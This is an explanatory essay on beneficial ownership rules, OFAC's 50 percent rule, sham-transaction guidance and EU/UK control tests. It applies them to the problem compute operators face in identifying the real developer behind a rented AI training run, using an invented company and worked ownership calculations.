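# Beneficial ownership rules and the OFAC 50 percent rule for identifying who is behind a training run

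## Owners, controllers and the company that signs the contract

Beneficial ownership rules require banks, companies or government agencies to find out which individuals own or control a company. Governments wrote them mostly to fight money laundering, tax evasion and sanctions evasion, in which accounts are often held in the name of a company created for the purpose. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body founded by the G7 in 1989, sets the international standards. FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023) is meant to help countries stop criminal gangs, corrupt officials and sanctions evaders from hiding money behind anonymous companies.

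Compute operators, the cloud providers and data-centre companies that rent out AI chips, now have a similar problem. They know who signed the rental contract, but they may not know who designed the model being trained on their chips or who will keep it afterwards.

Suppose that Tern Data, an invented company, rents 4,000 AI chips for three months and trains one large model on them. Who is behind the training run? Tern signed the contract. A corporate services firm holds all of Tern's shares on behalf of a property investor, who set Tern up and takes its profits but knows nothing about AI. An AI laboratory in another country chose the model's design and training data, and tells Tern when to start, change and stop the run. A phone maker that wants to use the model pays the bills for the chips directly, as an advance to the laboratory. The people who log in to the chips are engineers from a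 staffing agency. The finished model goes to the laboratory's sister company, which will sell it.

| Sense of "behind the run" | In the example | Where it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Signs the contract | Tern Data | Rental contract |
| Legally owns the customer | Corporate services firm | Tern's share register |
| Beneficially owns the customer | Property investor | Private agreement with the services firm |
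| Directs the run | AI laboratory | Its instructions to Tern |
| Pays | Phone maker | Bank transfers |
| Logs in | Agency engineers | Access logs |
| Receives the model | Laboratory's sister company | File transfers out of the data centre |

The example is contrived, but every piece of it has ordinary commercial uses, and nothing in it is illegal on its face. The real developer, meaning the organisation that directs a training run and ends up with the model, is here a corporate group: the laboratory gives the orders and its sister company keeps the result. (If the two were unrelated, say a university that designs a model for a ministry, there would be no single real developer, and an accurate answer would have to name both.)

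Only two of the seven rows are about ownership, and neither names the developer. An operator could correctly trace Tern's shares to the property investor and never learn of the laboratory. In other arrangements, tracing ownership does identify the developer, as when a laboratory rents chips through a company it wholly owns. Tracing can also go past the developer, for example to an investment fund that owns 60 percent of a start-up but may have no say in what the start-up trains. When does knowing a company's owners tell an operator who the real developer is?

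### Owners on paper and owners in fact

A company's legal owner is the person or company listed as the shareholder in its share register. Its beneficial owner is the individual who ultimately owns or controls it, directly or through others. In a small family business, the legal and beneficial owner are usually the same person.

Nominees can separate a company's named owners and directors from the people who control it. A nominee is a person or firm that holds shares or a directorship on behalf of another party, the nominator, who gives the nominee instructions. Where a nominee holds a controlling interest, the beneficial owner is the human being for whom the nominee ultimately acts, according to *Revisions to Recommendation 24 Part 4 Nominee Arrangements* (2024) from the FSRC, the financial regulator of the Caribbean island of Nevis. A nominee director routinely does a director's job on someone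 else's instructions and is never the beneficial owner, according to *Nominee Arrangements* (2024), a note from CFATF, FATF's Caribbean counterpart.

Tax Justice Network's *Strong on risks, loose on solutions* (2022), a campaign group's reply to a FATF consultation, gives the example of John, who holds 50 percent of Company A through five nominees with 10 percent each. The share register lists the nominees as five small shareholders and does not name John. A rule that covered only large registered shareholders would miss all five nominees and therefore John.

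*Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018), by FATF and the Egmont Group, notes that using a nominee is lawful in most countries. (The Egmont Group is a network of national agencies that collect financial intelligence.) An operator that finds a nominee has reason to ask whom the nominee acts for, but the use of a nominee alone does not show wrongdoing.

A shell company has no significant operations or assets of its own. A front company acts for someone else while appearing independent, and it may have real operations. The FATF–Egmont Group definition of a front company is narrower, covering only a fully functioning business that disguises illicit finance. If Tern has an office, staff and other customers, it is a front for the laboratory in the wider sense. If it exists only to sign this one contract, it is also a shell. A front with real operations is probably harder for an operator to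 spot, because an order for 4,000 AI chips looks odd from a company with no employees or history, but not from an established business with a website and a few engineers.

A subsidiary is a company that another company, its parent, owns or controls. A parent can have its own parent, and the company at the top of the group is the ultimate parent. A subsidiary is a separate legal entity that signs its own contracts and owes its own debts, while a branch is part of the same company at another address.

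A search for the beneficial owner ends at a human being, which is mostly what banks need. An operator that wants to know who is training a model mostly needs to identify an organisation, and a search for the ultimate parent ends at one. The name of a laboratory's largest shareholder may be of little use to the operator if that shareholder has never given an instruction about a model. Rules written to find beneficial owners can therefore work as intended without giving an operator the information it needs.

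### What a training run is, and how to measure one

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. The weights typically start out random. The chips process a batch of data, measure how far the model's output is from the target, and adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this for weeks or months. The finished weights are stored as a set of files, which anyone with access can copy. The operator gets its chips back when Tern's three months are up, but anyone who has the files can keep the model indefinitely.

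Large training runs need data centres because thousands of chips have to work on the same weights at once and keep exchanging results. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) explains that developers prefer one large, tightly connected cluster to the same number of chips scattered over several sites. Few developers can afford to build and maintain such a cluster, so most rent. The largest technology companies use their own, so there is no rental contract to examine. Rental orders on this scale cost tens of millions of dollars and usually go through a sales team, so someone at the data centre operator will have dealt with a representative of the customer.

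Some Chinese developers also rent because US export controls stop them from buying Nvidia's most advanced chips. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how a company that could not buy such a chip could still rent time on one outside China. The chip stays abroad, and the company uses it and eventually receives the weights over the network. In November 2026, Chinese AI companies were hurrying to rent more of this capacity because they expected Washington to restrict it, according to three people cited in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

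Two units of measurement recur in the rules and proposals. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Engineers describe the size of a training run by its total number of FLOP, and the speed of a chip by the number it performs each second. Take a chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the top speed of Nvidia's H100 on 16-bit numbers, and assume that it averages 40 percent of that, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. Three months is about 7.8 million seconds. Tern's run then comes to

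4,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The operator can estimate this without looking at the customer's code or data, because it bills by the chip-hour and Tern will have used about 8.6 million chip-hours. The estimate is an upper limit on the size of any single run. Egan and Heim point out that developers also use rented chips for trial versions and corrections, so total use may be two to four times what the final run needs.

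Total processing performance (TPP) is the US export-control measure of a chip's computing speed. It is the chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The chip above performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 16,000. Adding up the TPP of every chip in Tern's cluster gives 64 million. For comparison, a US rule of November 2026 on chips in data centres that serve Chinese customers has a threshold of 12 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

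A cluster's TPP is the same whether a customer rents it for an afternoon or a year, and an operator can calculate it before the contract starts. A FLOP total accumulates during the rental. An operator can't tell from either number whose model is being trained, so the operator can know the size of a run quite well while knowing almost nothing about the developer.

### Three US agencies with different questions

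The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, administers US sanctions. It publishes a list of blocked persons. US persons must freeze the property of anyone on the list and generally may not deal with them. OFAC also treats a company as blocked if blocked persons together own 50 percent or more of it.

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), also part of the Treasury, enforces the laws against money laundering. Those laws require banks to establish who their customers are and who owns them, usually identifying anyone who holds 25 percent or more, and to report suspicious activity. In 2023, when US cloud providers had no comparable duty to verify a customer's identity before giving it access to advanced AI chips, Egan and Heim proposed one modeled on banks' know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is and what it will use a service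 for.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, controls exports of sensitive goods, including AI chips. Exporters need a licence to send controlled goods to parties on its Entity List. In November 2026, BIS extended its controls to remote use of chips through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026).

Roughly, OFAC looks at who owns something, FinCEN at whose money it is, and BIS at where the goods go and who uses them. Tern could fully satisfy OFAC and FinCEN, because its investor is on no sanctions list and its money is clean, but that wouldn't show who is training the model.

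### Why checking names fails

The simplest check is to compare a customer's name with the government's lists. Screening software does this in seconds, and good software allows for aliases, misspellings and different Latin spellings of foreign names. This check catches a listed party that rents chips under its own name.

A listed party can get past a check of names against the sanctions list by registering a new company, because the company's name did not exist when the list was written. Better software for catching misspellings does not help, because a new name such as "Tern Data" is not a misspelling of a listed one.

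BIS explained in the Federal Register (2025) that Entity List restrictions had until then covered a listed company and its branches in the same country, even a branch trading under another name. They did not cover a legally separate subsidiary unless BIS listed it too. Listed companies could respond by creating new foreign companies, which BIS then had to identify and list in a further rule. When more appeared, BIS had to start again.

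In September 2025 BIS tried to get out of this cycle by automatically extending the restrictions to any company that listed parties own by half or more. Exporters would have to research ownership because, as the bureau acknowledged, the government's combined screening list would no longer include every restricted company. Kharon, which sells screening data, calculated that such a rule would cover thousands of additional subsidiaries, few of them on any government list. Kharon has an interest in the number being large, but even a much smaller one would mean that name screening was missing majority-owned subsidiaries that used no nominees or other disguise. The Trump administration suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 50% Affiliates Rule*.

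Looking up a company's owners catches what name screening misses when a listed party owns the new company, but it helps much less when somebody else owns the intermediary. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 a senior White House official accused Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi K3 model, of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best chips and of reaching them remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. If the accusation about Thailand is right and Moonshot owned the Thai party, checking that party's shareholders would have been enough to find the developer. But if the Thai party was an independent business selling computing time, its shareholders would lead only to its own investors, and an investigator would have to find Moonshot among its customers.

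## The OFAC 50 percent rule and its arithmetic

OFAC's 50 percent rule covers newly created companies based on who owns them, and BIS adopted the same idea in its September 2025 rule. Applying OFAC's rule takes only a list of blocked persons and a record of who owns what. A company can be blocked even if blocked persons have a claim on only a quarter of its profits, or stay unblocked even if they have a claim on more than half.

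### From one blocked owner to several

OFAC's February 2008 *Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons Whose Property and Interests in Property Are Blocked* required US persons to treat an entity as blocked if a blocked person owned 50 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly. US persons are, roughly, American individuals and companies, including American banks' foreign branches. At the time, OFAC did not add together the stakes of different owners, so two sanctioned business partners could each own 49 percent of a company without it being blocked.

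OFAC replaced that guidance with its *Revised Guidance* of 13 August 2014, under which it adds together the stakes of all blocked persons. A note on the legal website JD Supra called this a clear reversal of OFAC's earlier position. OFAC's FAQ page *Entities Owned by Blocked Persons (50% Rule)* gives the simplest case, in which blocked persons X and Y each own 25 percent of company A, and A is therefore blocked. The stakes are added together even if OFAC sanctioned the two owners under different programmes, such as those for Russia and drug trafficking.

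OFAC's list is formally called the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List, or SDN List. The law firm Morgan Lewis calls an unlisted company that falls under the rule a "shadow" SDN. Such companies can have little connection to the reason for the sanctions. After sanctioning the Russian oil company Lukoil, OFAC issued a licence in December 2025 to reduce the effect on ordinary customers of filling stations belonging to Lukoil's majority-owned subsidiaries outside Russia.

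### What a US person has to do

The owner of blocked (frozen) property keeps legal title, but a US person who holds it may not transfer or deal in it without OFAC's permission. OFAC defines property broadly to include money, goods, land, intangible assets and interests that may arise only in the future.

A bank that receives an application and an opening deposit from a blocked person must refuse the account and freeze the deposit rather than return it, according to OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). It must report the frozen money within 10 business days, with supporting documents, and again every year while it holds the money. If a forbidden transaction involves no blocked person, such as a transfer to an unsanctioned individual in Iran, the bank rejects and reports it but freezes nothing.

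If an American compute operator discovered halfway through Tern's three months that Tern was blocked, it would have to cut off access to the chips and freeze any rent paid in advance. It would probably also have to hold on to the half-trained weights on its disks and prevent anyone from copying them, since OFAC counts intangible assets as property.

Liability under US sanctions is strict, so OFAC can penalise a company that did not know it was dealing with a blocked person. Hughes Hubbard's *Sanctions in a Snap* (2025) describes a case in which OFAC stressed this. The investment firm IPI had allegedly made 51 transactions that indirectly involved Suleiman Kerimov, a sanctioned Russian oligarch. OFAC started its penalty calculation at about $14.4 million and said it would give weight to a lawyer's advice only if the lawyer had complete information.

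The maximum civil penalty per violation of the main sanctions statute is the greater of $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction. The Treasury Department's *Notice Inflation Adjustment to Maximum Civil Monetary Penalty* gives both figures, and the law firm Baker McKenzie reports that agencies did not raise their maximums for 2026. An operator could therefore face a penalty of up to $40 million on a $20 million chip rental.

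OFAC usually settles for far less than the maximum penalty. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, describes a case in which the maximum was $5.2 billion and the company paid $11.8 million. The company's failure to take due care counted against it. Care affects the size of the penalty, but a careful company can still be liable. The risk also extends beyond finance. Hughes Hubbard's *Sanctions in a Snap* (2026) reports that a Florida sports school paid $1.72 million over tuition and other dealings with two sanctioned individuals.

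### The calculation

OFAC explains indirect ownership through worked examples. The method behind them can be written as a short algorithm:

1. Put every listed person into a set, S.
2. For each entity outside S, add up the percentages that members of S hold in it directly.
3. If the total is 50 percent or more, put the entity into S.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a full pass adds nothing.

Every entity in S at the end is blocked. In symbols, with *w(s, e)* for the share of entity *e* that *s* holds directly, *e* joins S when

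Σ *w(s, e)* ≥ 0.5, summed over all *s* in S.

In one of OFAC's examples, listed person X owns 50 percent of A and 10 percent of B, and A owns 40 percent of B. The calculation starts with X in the set of blocked persons. A joins on the first pass because X owns half of it. X and A together own 50 percent of B, so B joins as well. The next pass adds nothing, and the calculation stops.

A client memo from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons* (2014), compares the rule's treatment of indirect ownership to a light switch. If blocked persons own at least half of a company, its holdings count in full at the next tier, and otherwise they don't count at all.

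The order in which companies are checked does not affect the result. Adding a company to the set can raise another company's total but never lower it, so a company that qualifies early still qualifies at the end. The calculation must finish, because each pass either adds a company or is the last.

It matters that the set begins with listed persons only, because shareholdings are sometimes circular. Suppose X, a listed person, owns 30 percent of A, A owns all of B, and B owns 20 percent of A. If the set already included A and B, both would stay in it, because X and B together own 50 percent of A. If the set begins with X alone, neither company is added, because X owns only 30 percent of A. OFAC's wording arguably fits either result, and none of its five examples of indirect ownership is circular. Beginning with listed persons only gives the more sensible result, because otherwise A's indirect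 stake in itself would count towards blocking it.

This calculation closely resembles the company control problem in computer science. *Recursive Rules with Aggregation* (2020) solves that problem in the same way, by applying the rule until nothing new follows. The result is a "least fixed point", the smallest set of conclusions that the rule supports. In the company control problem, one company controls another if it and the companies it controls together hold *more* than 50 percent of the other, whereas under OFAC's rule exactly 50 percent is enough.

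### Why OFAC does not multiply

Another way to measure indirect ownership is to multiply the stakes along a chain. If company A owns 60 percent of B, and B owns 30 percent of C, then A's indirect stake in C is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, or 18 percent. *De Facto Control* (2017), a paper on the law of corporate nationality, gives this example and argues that multiplication is the wrong way to measure voting power. With 60 percent of the votes in B, A can pass an ordinary motion there on its own, so it can decide how B votes its entire 30 percent of C.

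*COVID-19 and Company Knowledge Graphs* (Bellomarini, Benedetti and colleagues, 2020), a study of Italian companies by researchers mostly at the Bank of Italy, multiplies stakes along the ownership chain to follow dividends and checks for a majority at each tier to follow decisions. OFAC describes its rule as a test of ownership, but the arithmetic is much closer to the majority check.

The table shows OFAC's five examples of indirect ownership, in which X is the only listed person. The last column is not part of OFAC's calculation. It gives X's economic interest, found by multiplying the stakes along each chain and adding the results.

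| X holds | The companies hold | Stake that counts | Result | X's economic interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of A | A: 50% of B | 50% of B | B blocked | 25% |
| 50% of A, 50% of B | A and B: 25% of C each | 50% of C | C blocked | 25% |
| 50% of A, 10% of B | A: 40% of B | 50% of B | B blocked | 30% |
| 50% of A, 25% of B | A and B: 25% of C each | 25% of C | C not blocked | 18.75% |
| 25% of A, 25% of B | A and B: 50% of C each | 0% of C | C not blocked | 25% |

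X's economic interest is 25 percent in three of the five rows, but the company at the bottom of the ownership chain is blocked in only two of them. In the last row, A and B together own all of C, but X holds only a minority stake in each, so OFAC attributes none of C to X.

An example with two listed persons uses both halves of the rule. Suppose X and Y are listed, X owns 50 percent of A, and A and Y each own 25 percent of D. A is blocked because X owns 50 percent of it. D is also blocked because A and Y together own 50 percent of it, although the combined economic interest of X and Y in D is only 0.5 × 25 + 25 = 37.5 percent.

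If X's stake in A is 49 percent instead, A stays out of the set and its 25 percent of D no longer counts. The total for D falls from 50 percent to 25, so D is not blocked, although the economic interest of X and Y in D falls only from 37.5 percent to 37.25.

A company can also escape blocking when sanctioned persons' multiplied stakes exceed 50 percent. In an example from Cleary Gottlieb, two sanctioned persons, X and Y, each own 25 percent of Company A, and X also controls Company B and owns 45 percent of it. Company C is owned 20 percent by A, 60 percent by B and 20 percent by X directly. A is blocked and B is not, so only the stakes held by A and X count, and C is not blocked because they total 40 percent. Multiplying the stakes through each company gives X 52 percent of C and Y 5 percent, or 57 percent together.

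If OFAC instead multiplied the stakes at each tier, the sudden jump at the intermediate tiers would disappear, but the rule would be easy to evade in another way. Each 50 percent tier halves the multiplied stake, so after five tiers a listed person's interest would be about 3 percent, well below any plausible threshold. Under OFAC's actual method, all five companies are blocked.

OFAC's calculation determines whether a US person may deal with D, not who runs it. The rule adds the stakes of X and Y together even if they are strangers or rivals and neither has any say in what D does. Bellomarini and colleagues look for one controller at a time, and by their test neither X nor Y controls D.

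An operator could adapt the method by starting with a single AI laboratory instead of the sanctions list. The result would be every company that the laboratory owns by half or more, through any number of tiers. The computation would be manageable. A more complicated grouping of the Italian ownership network studied by Bellomarini and colleagues, which has about 7 million people and companies, took about two hours on one cloud machine. Getting complete shareholding data would be the difficulty, since one missing link can change the answer for every company below it.

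### What the rule leaves out

Under the rule, blocking extends only downwards, from a blocked owner to the entities it owns. Suppose OFAC listed the AI laboratory that directs Tern's training run. The laboratory's subsidiaries would be blocked, but its parent would not be, and neither would the sister company that receives and keeps the finished model, because the laboratory owns no part of either. Tern, which rents the chips, would not be blocked either, because it belongs to the property investor.

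The operator could still be breaking the law in a way the ownership calculation would not reveal. OFAC's 2014 guidance separately forbids transactions with a blocked person through a third-party intermediary, and renting chips to Tern for the laboratory's run would probably be such a transaction.

The rule also doesn't cover control without ownership. OFAC said in August 2020 that the rule "speaks only to ownership and not to control". If a sanctioned person runs a company but owns 45 percent of it, the company isn't automatically blocked, though OFAC can still list it by name. Under a few sanctions programmes, including the Cuba programme mentioned in the 2014 guidance, control can be enough to block a company.

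OFAC advises caution with companies that fall outside the rule but in which blocked persons hold a "significant" stake below 50 percent, or which they may control by other means. It gives no figure for "significant". One reason for caution is that OFAC may list the company later. If it did so in the second month of a three-month training run, an American operator would have to stop the run. Until then, US persons may generally do business with such a foreign company, as long as the transaction does not involve a blocked person.

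US persons may not negotiate with a blocked individual or enter into a contract that the individual signs, even if the individual is acting as an executive of a company that is not blocked. An operator therefore has to check the names of the people who negotiate and sign for a company, as well as its shareholders. This takes little effort and can reveal a connection that a share register would not show.

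A minority stake can also create obligations. If a blocked person owns 30 percent of an American company, for example, the company may be able to keep operating, but it must put any dividend it owes that shareholder into a blocked account instead of paying it out.

If blocked persons sell shares and their combined stake falls below 50 percent, the company is no longer automatically blocked, provided that the sale was genuine and took place entirely outside US jurisdiction. Property that a US person froze before the sale stays frozen. An operator would have to repeat the calculation whenever a customer's ownership changes, because a single check at signing would miss shares that blocked persons buy during the rental.

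### For and against a bright line

The best argument for a fixed threshold is that people can work out in advance what the law forbids. Two compliance departments with the same list and the same shareholder records should reach the same answer. *Recursive Rules with Aggregation* offers some evidence for this from the closely related control problem. In its tests, five different programs gave identical answers on every randomly generated ownership network. A test of "influence" would leave much more to judgement. Predictability matters more where liability is strict, because it seems harsh to punish a company for an honest mistake about a standard it could not apply with confidence.

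A threshold also lets people keep doing business with companies in which a blocked person is a small, passive investor. Without one, a sanctioned oligarch's 2 percent stake in a listed company could make everyone wary of dealing with it.

A sanctioned person who knows the 50 percent threshold can stay just below it. Torres Trade Law, a law firm, gives the example of a sanctioned person who owns 60 percent of a company and "sells" 20 percent to a relative or a shell company. That sale may be a sham, but a sanctioned person can also keep a large economic interest through genuine holdings. Suppose X, who is sanctioned, owns 49 percent of company D directly. Company B, which is not on the sanctions list, owns the other 51 percent, and X owns 49 percent of B. Neither B nor D is blocked, yet X's economic interest in D is 49 + 0.51 × 49, or about 74 percent. If a third such company, also 49 percent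 owned by X, holds the other 51 percent of B, X's interest in D rises to about 87 percent.

X gives up formal control of D in this arrangement, because outside shareholders hold a majority of the votes in B, and B holds a majority in D. X can count on running D only if the outsiders are friendly or are really acting for X. But friendly shareholders are not hard for a wealthy person to find, and the 50 percent calculation does not consider whether shareholders are friendly.

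Any threshold has this weakness. *Economic relativity* (2025), a paper on valuing corporate groups, describes threshold rules as simple and transparent, but criticizes them for the jump at the threshold and their insensitivity to smaller stakes. *α-Indirect Control in Onion-like Networks* (2021) illustrates the second problem with a British corporate group that has two people at the top, one with 50 to 75 percent and the other with 25 to 50 percent. At a 50 percent threshold, the second person counts as controlling nothing in the group. Lowering the threshold to 25 percent would include that person, but it would also include many investors who have no influence and would lead evaders to hold 24 percent.

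On balance, a bright line seems right for deciding which companies are blocked automatically, without notice and with strict liability for anyone who deals with them, but it's a poor guide to which customers deserve a closer look. A customer with a 49 percent blocked shareholder is in almost the same position as one with a 50 percent blocked shareholder, and an operator that stops asking questions at 49 has misunderstood the threshold's purpose. The law firm Jenner & Block similarly calls the rule "a floor, not a ceiling" for corporate checks in *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule*. The law firm Davis Polk goes further, arguing that OFAC's recent guidance on sham transactions is weakening the distinction between ownership and control.

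## Control without majority ownership

On paper, Suleiman Kerimov, the sanctioned Russian oligarch in the IPI case, did not own 50 percent or more of the offshore companies that held his American investments. According to Willkie's *OFAC blocks Delaware-based trust to prevent access by Russian oligarch* (2022), they belonged to Heritage Trust, a Delaware trust whose beneficiaries included one of his nephews. OFAC still froze the trust's assets, about $1.3 billion, in June 2022.

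A trust is an arrangement in which one party manages property for the benefit of others. It has no shareholders, so the 50 percent calculation is hard to apply. But US sanctions freeze any property in which a blocked person has an interest, if it is in the United States or a US person holds it. Under the 50 percent rule, once blocked persons own at least half of a company, OFAC automatically treats them as having an interest in everything the company owns. With Heritage, OFAC instead concluded from the facts that Kerimov had kept an interest in the trust's property.

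### Three penalties

OFAC (2025) imposed a penalty of $215,988,868, the legal maximum, on GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm. In 2016 the firm's senior managers twice visited Kerimov at his estate in France, and he agreed to put $20 million into an American company through them. After that they dealt with another nephew, Nariman Gadzhiev, who passed on instructions from "the Investor".

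OFAC sanctioned Kerimov in April 2018. GVA's lawyers advised that the Guernsey company holding the investment was not blocked because no listed person nominally owned half of it. In OFAC's view, this was wrong. The lawyers also warned that no sale could involve Kerimov, even indirectly. GVA then moved the investment to another of the trust's companies, tried twice to sell it, and prepared to distribute the underlying shares. During the 2019 sale attempt, GVA sent the terms to Gadzhiev for comment before formally proposing the sale to the trust's American fiduciary, who had the legal authority to approve it.

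OFAC valued the four dealings at $18.5 million, $20 million, $50 million and $18.5 million, a total of $107 million. Twice that total, $214 million, made up most of the penalty, and the rest was for failing to hand over documents.

IPI, the other investment firm, buys, builds and runs data centres, but Kerimov invested in its fund and was not a customer for its computers. One of the trust's companies committed $50 million to the fund, half of it after a senior IPI employee spent an afternoon with Kerimov in Nice. According to OFAC (2025), IPI responded to the 2018 sanctions by hiring sanctions lawyers, running the names in its documents through screening software, which found no match, and obtaining written confirmation that Kerimov had no affiliation with the company or its owners. The lawyers advised that IPI need not freeze the account, because Kerimov did not formally own half of the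 company. Nobody had told them about the meeting in Nice, or that Kerimov's nephew spoke for him. IPI settled for $11,485,352, a fifth less than the starting figure.

In the last case, a lawyer and former US government official served as fiduciary of a sanctioned oligarch's family trust. OFAC (2025) names neither the trust nor the oligarch. The lawyer consulted several law firms and relied on an opinion that the trust did not appear to be blocked. That opinion was based partly on the belief that the oligarch's relative, who had no formal authority, played no real part in running the trust. OFAC found that the relative's role had continued, that it let the oligarch keep control of decisions, and that this control indicated a property interest. The lawyer paid $1,092,000 over 122 apparent violations.

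### What makes a transfer a sham

OFAC set out its approach in *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion*, published on 31 March 2026. In a sham transaction, a blocked person makes a transfer or arrangement to "conceal—rather than genuinely extinguish—a continuing interest in property". Legal title moves, but the blocked person still uses the property, benefits from it or decides what happens to it.

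OFAC's examples are mostly family arrangements. One oligarch put his private jet into a trust for his wife and kept flying in it. Vladimir Potanin, one of Russia's richest men, transferred a Cypriot company to four Liechtenstein foundations, one for each of his young children. OFAC concluded that he still had an interest in the foundations and stopped their money from moving through American banks before it put them on the sanctions list in 2024.

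OFAC lists seven red flags. Davis Polk's *OFAC guidance on “sham transactions” erodes the Fifty Percent Rule for ownership* (2026) points out that most of them also have innocent explanations. The explanations below for family transfers, complex structures and timing are the firm's, and the others are illustrations.

| Red flag | Why it is suspicious | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Price or terms that unrelated parties would not agree to | A real seller wants market value | The seller is in a hurry |
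| Transfer to a relative or close associate | The recipient may be holding the property for the blocked person | Rich people often put assets in trust for dependants |
| No clear purpose, or a recipient with no relevant experience | Somebody else may be managing the property | The recipient is new to the business |
| Needlessly complex structure, especially in places with weak supervision | Extra layers hide the owner | Commercial or legal reasons for the layers |
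| Blocked person still helps to use, manage or dispose of the property | Little has changed except the title | A short handover after a real sale |
| Transfer shortly before or after the sanctions | The blocked person had a motive to hide the property | Genuine sales cluster at the same time |
| Evasive answers, or none, about the blocked person's role | Someone may be concealing an interest | The person asked doesn't know, or owes a duty of confidence |

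No red flag or combination of red flags is conclusive, and OFAC tells companies to weigh all the circumstances. Evidence of a sale at market value between unrelated parties helps show that a transfer was genuine. The guidance lacks the force of law, and OFAC recommends this analysis only where information suggests that a blocked person previously had a documented interest in the property.

That last condition makes it less useful to a compute operator. The laboratory behind Tern's training run never owned Tern, so the operator has no share transfer to examine. In a more relevant OFAC example, a company sanctioned for drug trafficking reincorporated under a new name, with new owners on paper, and kept operating. A sanctioned AI laboratory could do the same, and the operator might then see the same engineers and code under an unfamiliar company name.

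### Does the 50 percent rule still draw a line?

Davis Polk argues that the 2026 guidance and the trust cases are hard to reconcile with the 50 percent rule. For years, OFAC and sanctions lawyers had described the rule as a bright line based on ownership alone. OFAC had warned about sham sales before, in an FAQ on blocked persons who reduce their stakes below 50 percent, but the firm had understood that to mean sales in which the seller secretly kept ownership. The 2026 guidance refers to "interests" of any kind. On a broad reading, a company could be blocked because a blocked person can influence it or benefit from it, even if that person never owned half. Davis Polk also complains that OFAC gives no example of a company looking into a red flag and properly concluding that the property is not blocked.

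Other firms see less of a change. Freshfields notes that the 50 percent rule was never a safe harbour, meaning a guarantee that a company below the threshold is safe to deal with. OFAC's older warnings about control and indirect dealings support that reading. But Jenner & Block agrees with Davis Polk that OFAC had historically applied the rule strictly by nominal ownership.

Davis Polk also objects that OFAC punished people who had relied on legal advice consistent with OFAC's published guidance. This objection is weaker in two of the three cases, because GVA's lawyers had warned it against indirect dealings with Kerimov and IPI had kept the most important facts from its lawyers. It is stronger for the individual fiduciary, who consulted several firms and still had to pay, although OFAC believed this person knew the family well enough to see through the arrangement.

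OFAC does not appear to have answered the criticism directly. It revised batches of its FAQs in September and October 2026, but neither OFAC's *Transnational Criminal Organizations Designations; Counter Terrorism Designation* (2026) nor the October list reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *OFAC updates Frequently Asked Questions on Blocking & Rejecting* (2026) includes the FAQs on the 50 percent rule, numbers 398 to 402. One FAQ revised in October still cites the rule without qualification. OFAC came closest to an answer before the criticism, in the IPI settlement, where it said that counting shares "may be sufficient" in some cases, while opaque structures or proxies may call for a more exhaustive analysis. The rule therefore still reliably identifies companies that are blocked, but it has become a weaker assurance that a company isn't, at least for anyone who knows that a blocked person is involved.

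### Control in EU and UK law

EU and UK sanctions rules explicitly cover control. The EU's ownership threshold is half, much like OFAC's. Guidance from the Council of the EU also lists signs of control, any one of which is normally enough to establish it unless there is evidence to the contrary. They include the power to appoint or remove most of a company's board, a majority of votes secured by agreement with other shareholders, a contractual right to dominant influence, the right to use all or part of the company's assets, and responsibility for its debts. The list also covers a person who exercises dominant influence without a formal right to it, for example through a front company.

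In the UK, a sanctioned person owns or controls a company if they hold more than 50 percent of its shares or votes, or have the right to appoint or remove most of its board. A stake of exactly 50 percent meets OFAC's ownership threshold but not the UK's. Cleary Gottlieb's *UK sanctions framework* also explains a much broader test, in regulation 7(4) of the Russia sanctions regulations. This test is met if one would reasonably expect the sanctioned person to be able to get the company's affairs run as they wish, even if they have never done so.

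In October 2023 the English Court of Appeal showed how broadly those words might be read. Two Russian banks were suing Boris Mints and others in London, and the defendants argued that sanctions stood in the way. The defendants lost on the main point, and A&O Shearman's *Losing control* explains that English courts may give judgment in favour of sanctioned parties. In comments that did not bind later courts, the judges also thought that President Putin, who is under UK sanctions, could take control of Russian companies if and when he wished. Chambers' *Sanctions 2025* (2025) summarises the reasoning as meaning that the broad test could apply to any company in Russia. Taken literally, this would make a Russian company's share register irrelevant to whether a sanctioned person controls it.

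The UK government rejected the idea within six weeks. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Control Test in the UK's Sanctions Framework* (2023), it would not automatically treat a public body as controlled by the official in charge of it, and it would look for evidence of control over private companies case by case. Chambers notes that this effectively prevents the UK's sanctions office from basing enforcement on the broader theory.

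The High Court soon narrowed the test as well. Litasco, the trading company of the Russian oil group Lukoil, sued the African oil company Der Mond for money it was owed. Der Mond argued that it could not pay because Putin controlled Litasco. The judge disagreed, holding that the test concerns existing influence, not power that someone might seize later. Simmons & Simmons' *Ownership and control of Russian entities* draws a working list from this judgment and one from 2024. A court will want evidence of a legal right to control the company, decisive influence in use, or legal means to obtain ownership or control.

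### Applying each kind of test

A control test could identify the developer in Tern's case, which no calculation with Tern's shares can do. If Tern exists only for this contract, the laboratory's instructions cover nearly everything it does, and an English court could well find that the laboratory controls it.

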